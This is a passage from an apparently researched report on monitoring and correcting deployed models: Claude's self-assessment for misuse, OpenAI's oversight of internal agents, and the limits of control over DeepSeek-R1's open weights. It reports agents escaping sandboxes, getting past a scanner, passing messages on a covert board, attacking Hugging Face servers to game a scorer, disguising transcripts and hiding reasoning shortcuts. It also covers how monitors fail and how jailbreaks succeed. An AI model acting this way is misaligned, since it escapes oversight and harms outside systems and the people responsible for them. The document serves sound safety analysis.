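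The method takes little compute because the model has already processed the conversation. For every token, each layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, that the model uses to process later tokens. The serving software stores them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. When Claude finishes an answer, the cache covers the whole conversation. If the conversation has 10,000 tokens, a 40-token instruction and a 10-token assessment add only 50 tokens for the model to process. A separate monitor would have to process all 10,000, and usually a long set of rules as well.

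凤凰网 reports that on live traffic the assessments added less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model, and that each took about ten tokens of output. Ten tokens is very short for a sentence of explanation, so that figure may cover only the coded part of the report. Anthropic's probe-based filter adds about as little computation, so the best reason to use self-assessment as well is that it covers many more kinds of harm and gives a reason for each flag.

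The short instruction is enough because Anthropic trained Claude on its safety rules beforehand. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full rules and wrote model assessments for Claude to imitate. During this fine-tuning, the training software counted only errors in the assessment, so Claude did not learn to imitate the harmful requests or the answers that came before it. Reinforcement learning followed, with six measures of success:

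- a valid format
- a correct decision on whether to flag the conversation
- the right category of harm
- the right subcategory
- a correct report of whether Claude had refused
- a priority score close to the stronger model's

### What the 78% figure means

Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's assessments with those of a stronger classifier, a language model given written instructions. At a 1% false-positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority.

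These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. For example, the stronger classifier might flag 700 out of 1,000 harmful conversations, along with 300 harmless ones. Self-assessment would match 780 of the classifier's 1,000 flags, and between 480 and 700 of those could be harmful conversations. It might also catch anywhere from none to all of the 300 harmful conversations that the classifier missed, so its real catch rate could be anywhere from 48% to 100%. Any harmful conversation that only Claude flagged would count as a false positive.

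Human labels would be a better standard, though people disagree about borderline cases, and checking a large sample would mean reading many private conversations. The comparison with a stronger classifier still shows that the cheaper method does nearly as well as that classifier on the most serious cases but falls considerably further behind on the rest.

凤凰网 also describes a test of four models of different sizes. At the same 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, presumably on different conversations from those behind the 78% figure. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 forum post, had already argued that stronger general models should be better at spotting misuse because it is a capability like any other.

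To test how well Claude recognises new kinds of misuse, Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then checked whether Claude could still catch them. Its catch rate hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. A developer can therefore hope to catch some harms it has not listed, although Claude's initial training had certainly covered fraud and hacking.

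### What other monitors had missed

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. In the most serious case that 凤凰网 recounts, self-assessment flagged more than 100,000 severe violations involving child abuse, all from one API customer. Anthropic reported the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. An API customer can be a business that passes on requests from many users, so the violations could have come from a few people or many.

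In September, the self-assessment led Anthropic to a gang that was using Claude Code to write scripts for romance scams on a large scale. It also flagged attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models, and some cases in which Claude had acted without a user's authorisation.

These cases show that the method adds something to the existing monitors, but not how reliable it is, because Anthropic could list the method's successes without counting its false positives.

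### The trouble with a model judging itself

A separate monitor cannot use Claude's KV cache, because the stored numbers work only with the model that computed them. To avoid reprocessing the conversation, Anthropic has to have the same model answer the user and judge the conversation for misuse.

In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that a prompt that gets Claude to cooperate with misuse may also distort its assessment. Smaller moderation models understand less of the context, but the prompt was not written to fool them. The objection is strong, though a separate monitor that reads the whole conversation also reads the jailbreak and may be fooled by it too. O'Shei expects companies to use both kinds of check.

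Anthropic's own test supports the concern. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic used the assessments to block attacks in real time, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. The attackers could see which attempts failed and reword them until one worked. Many of the successful prompts must have gotten past both the model and its assessment.

Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment only offline, where an attacker gets no immediate sign that Claude has flagged a message. Attackers usually make several attempts before one succeeds, and the failed attempts may reveal them, although Claude's judgement is no more reliable offline against a prompt that already works.

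The assessments can also inherit blind spots from the model used to teach Claude to make them. If the classifier they are compared against has the same blind spots, the 78% figure will not reveal them. A future model that deceives its users could also lie in its assessments, so self-assessment is a poor way to catch a model's deliberate misconduct.

### From a flag to a ban

Because harm is rare, most flags would be wrong even at a 1% false-positive rate, and Anthropic does not send every flag to a person. Each night its software groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team.

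Grouping conversations by account makes the flags much more informative. If each harmless conversation has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, an account with 20 harmless conversations has about a 0.1% chance of getting three or more flags. If 10 of the 20 are harmful and Claude catches 78% of those, three or more flags are almost certain. In practice, the errors are not independent. For example, a company that tests its clients' security will send similar requests all day, and Claude may wrongly flag most of them.

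For such customers, Anthropic can add a note to the assessment instruction, for example that the organisation has a legitimate reason to look for flaws in a particular piece of software. In Anthropic's tests, Claude then accepted work on the named software and still flagged attacks on other targets.

Under its *Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic may warn users it suspects of a violation, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. A ban does little to stop a determined offender who can easily open a new account, so the company also tries to block fraudulent sign-ups.

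Flagged conversations also help Anthropic improve its other safeguards. Staff can use them to find weaknesses in the real-time classifiers. Adjusting a classifier often takes one to ten days, according to the 2025 safeguards report. The safety team can also propose changes to the system prompt or the reward signals used in training.

A threat intelligence team investigates the most serious cases further. It compares an account's activity with normal patterns, checks it against outside evidence such as industry reports, and monitors hacker forums. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations. Claude carried out most of the operation without human help.

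Anthropic publishes cases of misuse so that other developers can recognise them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including fake dating apps built to defraud their users and surveillance systems for tracking dissidents. The company shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

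Only one of these cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. That could be because the stronger filters around those models worked, or because the models were widely available for only a short part of the period. Anthropic also chose the cases for being notable and new, so the report is a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is.

### Customers who were promised that nothing would be kept

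Comparing conversations over weeks conflicts with a promise Anthropic made to some business customers. Under its *Zero data retention* terms for Claude Code, Anthropic processes prompts and answers in real time and does not store them afterward, unless it needs to in order to comply with the law or combat misuse.

The 30-day storage rule that came with Fable 5 applied even to these customers. Anthropic says the change did not affect consumer accounts, because it already kept their conversations.

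CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that many businesses, including banks, healthcare providers and law firms, could not adopt the models because the new rule conflicted with their privacy obligations. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, some independent evaluators also withheld their private test questions from Fable 5, so a rule meant to improve monitoring made outside testing harder.

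On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. A customer can store its activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. The software sends any flags to the customer, whose staff review them.

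Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers. Customers also need people to investigate the flags, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

Anthropic has said the arrangement gives the same privacy as zero retention. That is true in that none of its employees has to read the data, but the conversations are still kept for about 30 days, and Anthropic's software analyses them. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that customers must keep data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, and that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

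The arrangement works well where the customer is the victim. A bank has a strong reason to act quickly if someone steals its credentials, and it knows better than Anthropic what each employee should be doing. The arrangement works less well when the customer's own managers are responsible, because the warning goes to the organisation under suspicion. An attacker who uses accounts at several companies may also be harder to spot if each company reviews only its own flags.

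*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the service entered public beta in November 2026. Before then, Anthropic had let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, temporarily giving up the stored records it had said it needed to detect the most sophisticated misuse.

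## Monitoring agents at work: OpenAI's internal deployments

Claude's self-assessment mainly looks for users who misuse a model. An agent can also do harm by taking steps its user never authorised, even when the user has asked for nothing wrong. OpenAI monitors its employees' agents for such steps, including agents running on models the public cannot use. In 2026 this monitoring led the company to withdraw one model from its staff for repairs. Around the same time, agents broke into another company's servers during an evaluation that the monitors did not cover.

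### Judging a whole session

An agent working for hours or days may take thousands of actions, such as reading files, running commands and opening web pages. Many safety controls check these actions one at a time, blocking the forbidden ones and asking the user to approve the sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that this is not enough for long sessions, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

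In OpenAI's example, a model working on a problem noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to retrieve them. An automatic scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then got past the scanner in several steps and wrote openly, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so.

Rare faults also become more likely over long sessions. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something unwanted at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in n steps is 1 − 0.9999^n, which is about 0.1% for 10 steps and 39% for 5,000. A monitor that checks each step separately also has more chances to be wrong. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step, it would raise about five false alarms in every 5,000-step session, and people would soon stop reading them.

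Reading an agent's steps together gives a monitor much more evidence than reading each one alone. Retrying a blocked request is ordinary, for example, but it is more suspicious if the agent wrote an hour earlier that it wanted to get around the block. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 goes wrong, and five particular steps are each five times as common in bad sessions as in good ones. Seeing one of them raises the probability of a bad session to only about 0.05%. Seeing all five, if they are independent, multiplies the odds by 5⁵ = 3,125 and raises the probability to about 24%.

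### The March 2026 monitor

OpenAI described its system for monitoring its internal coding agents in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a monitor built with the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews each session after it ends. The monitor analyses the agent's tool use and its written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a task before acting. It looks for behaviour that does not fit what the user wanted or that breaks internal security and compliance rules, grades how serious it is, and sends suspicious cases to people for review.

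OpenAI used the system across its standard internal deployments. The company later said that before July its monitors had covered "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use and many of its largest training runs.

This is offline monitoring, so it can find a fault but cannot stop it. The delay matters little for a 20-minute session, but an agent that works for several days could do lasting damage before the review begins.

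Researchers had good reason at the time to think that reviewing records would work. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something, and in five its deception could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every case. METR relied mostly on what companies had published, and could not rule out much worse incidents that companies had missed or not disclosed.

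### A pause in internal use

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and at first allowed staff only limited, monitored use. This use soon revealed behaviour that the tests before deployment had not. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they reached the limits of their sandbox (an isolated computer environment), but this one often kept trying to get past them and sometimes succeeded.

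One case came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which entrants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results publicly on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then submitted its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method. Six later record submissions cited it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced.

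OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these. It turned the failures into new tests, which resembled real sessions more closely in length and content. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions went on, so it trained this one to remember them for longer. A new monitor follows each session as it develops. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm is false. Users also got better ways to inspect what a long-running agent has done.

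The person who set the task is well placed to judge an alarm because they know best what the agent was allowed to do. But they also want the task finished, and after a few false alarms they may approve the next flagged action without checking it. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative and was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### What the replay could show

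Before restoring limited access, OpenAI rebuilt a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. In the several weeks between restoring access and 20 July, it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

A footnote describes an important weakness in this method. A model may not repeat the same unwanted action in a replay, because its output is partly random and OpenAI could not rebuild each environment perfectly. For example, if the model misbehaved again in 20 of 50 replays and the monitor caught 12 of those, 42 replays would have ended without a missed action, even though the monitor missed 40% of the attempts. The useful figure is the share of actual attempts caught, but OpenAI published no counts.

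Even if a monitor caught all of a small sample of 20 independent attempts, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The replays also tested only kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about. Because they used sessions chosen for having gone wrong, they cannot show how often the monitor interrupts harmless work.

The label "low severity" also deserves some caution. In one missed case, the model explored machines it had no good reason to visit, and tried and failed to enter some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine. The damage was small partly because that command happened to time out before it ran.

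### Whether the repair reached the cause

Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing what happened, but thought the company had left the main fault in place because the monitor catches escape attempts without removing the model's motivation to make them. He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence around a model that is plausibly well behaved. But if a model keeps trying to get around its restrictions, he expects monitoring to fail once models become capable enough.

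He also doubted that forgetting was the real problem, and OpenAI's examples support him. Forgetting might explain why the model submitted its speedrun result to the wrong place, but not why a model wrote down its intention to get past a scanner and then did so.

OpenAI's best reply is that better scores on the new tests went together with safer behaviour in real use. Anthropic found a weaker link when it trained Claude on scenarios resembling its honeypots, because the training improved test results much more than behaviour elsewhere. But OpenAI's new tests came from the same deployment in which it then measured the improvement, so the result gives little evidence about unfamiliar work. Keeping some incidents out of training would give a better check.

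### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July, the day after publishing its account of the pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had removed many of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a smaller part.

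Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, got internet access and entered outside systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, running their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloading four private code repositories.

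OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, as OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to the evaluation but advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and repair it |
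| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the intrusion |

OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers nine days after the compromise began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. On 17 July, before making that identification, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data.

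OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's monitors of written reasoning did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since many of the agents wrote plainly about what they were doing. But the investigation had helped OpenAI improve its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence of how they would handle something new.

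Better detection would not have been enough. On 27 June the alert worked, and responders correctly traced the activity to agents in the evaluation, but they let it continue. The breach came two weeks later. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen some of it in May.

OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts addresses this. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they should pause the work. This makes pausing the default, whereas the responders in June needed a reason to stop. The rule helps only if the system rates the alert as severe, and false alarms will sometimes interrupt expensive research. OpenAI is also building tools to end an evaluation automatically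 when nobody responds.

An hour would probably have been fast enough here, but not by much. METR found that more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. If a future group of agents moves faster, the software may have to pause the work before anyone reads the alert.

### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour to four patterns: gaming the test, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one a model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. A developer could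 use these findings to decide where to monitor most closely.

METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the required answers, and attacked mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make those answers look legitimate. OpenAI partly agrees, and adds that its scorer never made the check the agents were guarding against, so the effort gained them nothing.

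Training had probably encouraged some of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods. One agent earned a high score by copying the program it was supposed to recreate. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise a broken task and stop or ask for help, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

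The company also ran the same kind of test with the setup and system prompt from its products, which could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These preliminary experiments suggest that the released products are much safer than the models were in the evaluation. They also support Mowshowitz's objection, since the weights still contain a tendency that the surrounding instructions suppress. Such instructions can change overnight, as they did in Grok's case.

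Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents. Outsiders need the prompt to judge how far the agents departed from their instructions. The episode would look rather different if the prompt told them to succeed by any means than if it set clear limits.

### Incidents that governments and outsiders learned of late

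On 18 June, as problems were building up before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that the company told the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident publicly about two weeks after that.

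*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent had reached public and non-public files. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese said that investigators did not at that stage believe it had accessed personal information. OpenAI's review found no sign that it had reached individual patients' records. Albanese still called the breach unacceptable and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been compromised. Some of the later delay may have been on the Australian side. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

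The right remedy depends on when OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach. It needed better monitoring if it found the breach only in September, but a rule about whom to tell if it knew in July. OpenAI may have found the breach while searching millions of past training and evaluation runs for misbehaviour, a search it began after the Hugging Face breach.

In another case, OpenAI's agents made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki from mid-May, using it as a message board. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about this for weeks before outside researchers published the evidence. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. In a statement quoted in CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*, the company conceded that its disclosure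 practices had to expand and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour in training, testing and use.

The lack of a standard is a weak excuse for not telling the people affected. A case that teaches researchers nothing new may still matter a great deal to whoever runs the website. Others also had reason to want a warning. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built, and sent tens of thousands of requests to a single news page at Vanderbilt University. Outside researchers again did much of the tracing.

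Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. That could mean that the new controls worked, or that OpenAI had searched those months more thoroughly. The number of published cases is not enough to tell which, and it would also rise if the company became more honest.

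### Why monitors need readable reasoning

Much of what OpenAI and METR know about the agents' motives comes from the reasoning the agents write down. Actions alone can be ambiguous. An agent that opens an unfamiliar file may be lost, curious or looking for a way out, and a monitor can tell which far more easily if the agent writes down its reason. But a model may not write down everything that affects its actions, and training can make it write down less.

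In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google's October 2026 account of that model, Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have made this look like a success, and a monitor that relied on the model's admissions would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts.

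Suppose a model earns 1 point for finishing a task and loses 0.5 whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Finishing with a shortcut then earns 0.5 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't, so training rewards an unmentioned shortcut as much as honest work. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This is a problem for any developer that wants to train away the behaviour its monitors find. OpenAI is making wider use of graders that judge how a model completed a task, as well as whether it did. If those graders penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the training could weaken the monitors OpenAI now relies on. Judging the model's actions is less likely to weaken the monitors, although the model might still learn to hide those actions.

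Agents have tried to falsify the record of their actions. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained passages that an agent had successfully disguised, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a separate copy of the record. After what happened in July, no developer should let an agent write to the only copy.

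### Checks from outside

METR's investigation was unusually open. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that it had kept in mind the need not to discourage companies from inviting investigators.

The terms also kept METR from examining some of the most important questions. OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. METR therefore could not assess why the warnings in May and June had so little effect. There was also so much material that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

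METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings, The Decoder reports. Apollo Research wants outsiders involved before anything goes wrong. In October 2026 it proposed four claims that every developer's safety case on scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what people want) should make. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Evaluators embedded in the company would verify the claims, which would require deep and lasting access.

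Apollo Research has also proposed assessing whole training runs, because it expects that tests of the finished model won't be enough to detect scheming. Assessors would examine intermediate versions of the model, its training tasks and reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. An assessor with that access might have noticed in May that agents were communicating without permission, and could have asked why nobody had acted. Apollo plans to offer such assessments, so it would benefit if developers adopted them. An embedded evaluator would also depend on the developer's continued goodwill, unless a law or contract protected its access.

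Outsiders can find some evidence of agents misbehaving without any internal access. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, as screenshots or links to shared conversations. Software screened the transcripts and scored them from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 698 incidents that scored 5 or more. Agents had disregarded direct instructions, lied to users and got around safeguards. Some incidents caused harm, such as the loss of important files, but none was catastrophic.

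Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4%, but this doesn't measure how often AI systems scheme. The researchers searched for posts containing words related to scheming, which raises the figure. They could also find only behaviour that a user had noticed and chosen to post on X with an image or link, so they would miss the best-hidden cases. Screenshots are easier to fake than shared links, and people are more likely to post strange behaviour.

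Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest probably does not explain the whole increase. But the number of people using agents may also have grown quickly, and each agent may have been doing more work. To find out whether agents were behaving worse, the researchers would need to know how many hours agents worked each month, which the companies running them are in the best position to supply.

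## When the weights can be downloaded: DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI could pause its internal model because the model ran only on OpenAI's computers. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave up that option for its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, when it published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. DeepSeek can still use every means of correction described so far on the models it runs itself, in a chat app and through an API, but it has almost no control over the copies other people download.

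### What the developer loses

People who download a model run it on their own or rented machines, so the developer does not see their conversations or any misuse or ordinary faults in them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer also cannot trace a case of misuse back to its source. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, wrote the framework together.

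A developer can publish a safety classifier along with the weights, which helps honest users avoid accidents, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it or any other filter outside the model. Only the safety training in the weights comes with every copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1's safety training included a stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The developer also can no longer withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI could roll back its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it could not roll back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could delete its own download page or publish a better version, but neither would change the copies people already had.

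### Two official versions and a retrained one

On 28 May 2025 DeepSeek released an update, R1-0528, which it said performed better and made up fewer facts. DeepSeek told API customers they would not need to change how they used the service, and published the new weights separately. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* reports that the update had the same permissive licence.

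Other companies that host the model added the update at different times. GitHub (2025) offered it on 4 June, a week after DeepSeek. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* (2025) lists a release date of 9 June, and Google Cloud's *DeepSeek R1 (0528)* lists 8 July, 41 days after DeepSeek's release. Customers may have switched even later.

DeepSeek still offered the January version on Hugging Face eight months after release. Even if DeepSeek had deleted that page, people could have downloaded the model from other pages, such as Unsloth's *DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek had also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, that it had trained on R1's output. R1-0528 did not change any of those.

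By then the AI search company Perplexity had made its own correction. R1 avoided questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, and in February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version that answers them. According to There's AI For That's *R1 1776*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected some 40,000 user prompts about them. It then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and AI judges. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the model kept its mathematical and reasoning ability.

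DeepSeek has to follow Chinese censorship rules, so it was unlikely to make this repair itself. Perplexity had started from the January weights, so it would have had to repeat the training on R1-0528 to combine its repair with the May improvements.

| Measure | DeepSeek's app and API | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 update | DeepSeek installed it | Only where somebody installed the new weights |
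| Perplexity's retraining | No effect | Only R1 1776 and models made from it |
| Restrictions on the app | Effective in the countries concerned | No effect |
| A filter added by one host | No effect | Only that host's customers |

### Restrictions on the app and tests of the weights

Governments first acted against the app, mostly over privacy. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and in February South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months. Neither measure affected downloaded copies of the model, but these didn't raise the same privacy concern. As Hartford points out in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, a model running on a company's own machines sends DeepSeek no data.

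Faults in the model's behaviour are different, because they come with the weights. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and the newer DeepSeek V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results:

- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.
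- Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions that took them away from the user's task. In simulations, they sent phishing emails and stole login credentials.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

The evaluation had a political purpose. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", and Hartford dismissed it as an attempt to control the narrative. The hijacking result still matters to any company that uses R1, because the company itself would be the victim. The jailbreak result matters less for downloaded copies than for the app, because, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) acknowledges, people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well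 it resists jailbreaks.

NIST describes R1-0528 as the most secure of the three models, so people who kept the January version or moved to V3.1 had less protection. DeepSeek could add a filter to its own service in response to the findings, but it could help people running the models elsewhere only by publishing better weights or advice.

### How long old versions stay in use

DeepSeek cannot report what share of users still choose R1 each day, because it cannot monitor most copies of the model. OpenAI could report that figure for GPT-4o when it retired the model from ChatGPT.

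Downloads roughly indicate continuing interest. Hugging Face counted 57,030 downloads of R1 1776 in one month of autumn 2025, more than half a year after its release. By then other people had made 11 fine-tuned versions of it and 12 compressed ones. But one download can serve thousands of users or none, and some software downloads the same model repeatedly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but it is a reason not to treat downloads as evidence of use.

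If 10% of the people still running an old version replaced it each month, about 28% of the original users (0.9¹²) would still be running it after a year. By contrast, OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day and reached everyone.

### What hosts and companies can still do

R1 has 671 billion weights, so at one byte each they take up 671 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Many people therefore use large open-weight models through a hosting company. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March 2026.

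A host can do most of what a closed developer can with the traffic on its own machines, including running classifiers and probes, comparing conversations across an account, and banning customers. Tse and colleagues see hosting platforms and the companies that build on the models as the main remaining means of control. But a banned customer can move to another host, and the smallest models trained on R1's output can run on a laptop.

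Sites that distribute weights can remove models that break their rules, but Casper and colleagues write that Hugging Face and similar sites struggle to find these models reliably, given how many models they carry. People have published thousands of text models that they altered specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers are developing ways to tell from a model's weights which earlier model it came from. This could help a site find altered copies of a model it has already banned. Removing a listing makes a model harder to get, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using it and upload it elsewhere.

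A company that runs its own copy has more control than a customer of DeepSeek's API, because it can correct the model by any of the usual methods, including fine-tuning. It also has to do its own monitoring, because nobody else will fix its copy if it misses a finding like CAISI's. Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, according to Tse and colleagues, so the company needs to repeat its safety tests after adapting the model.

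### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Since a developer cannot rely on filters after release, it might instead prevent the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing biology texts that might help someone make a weapon from the training data, then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

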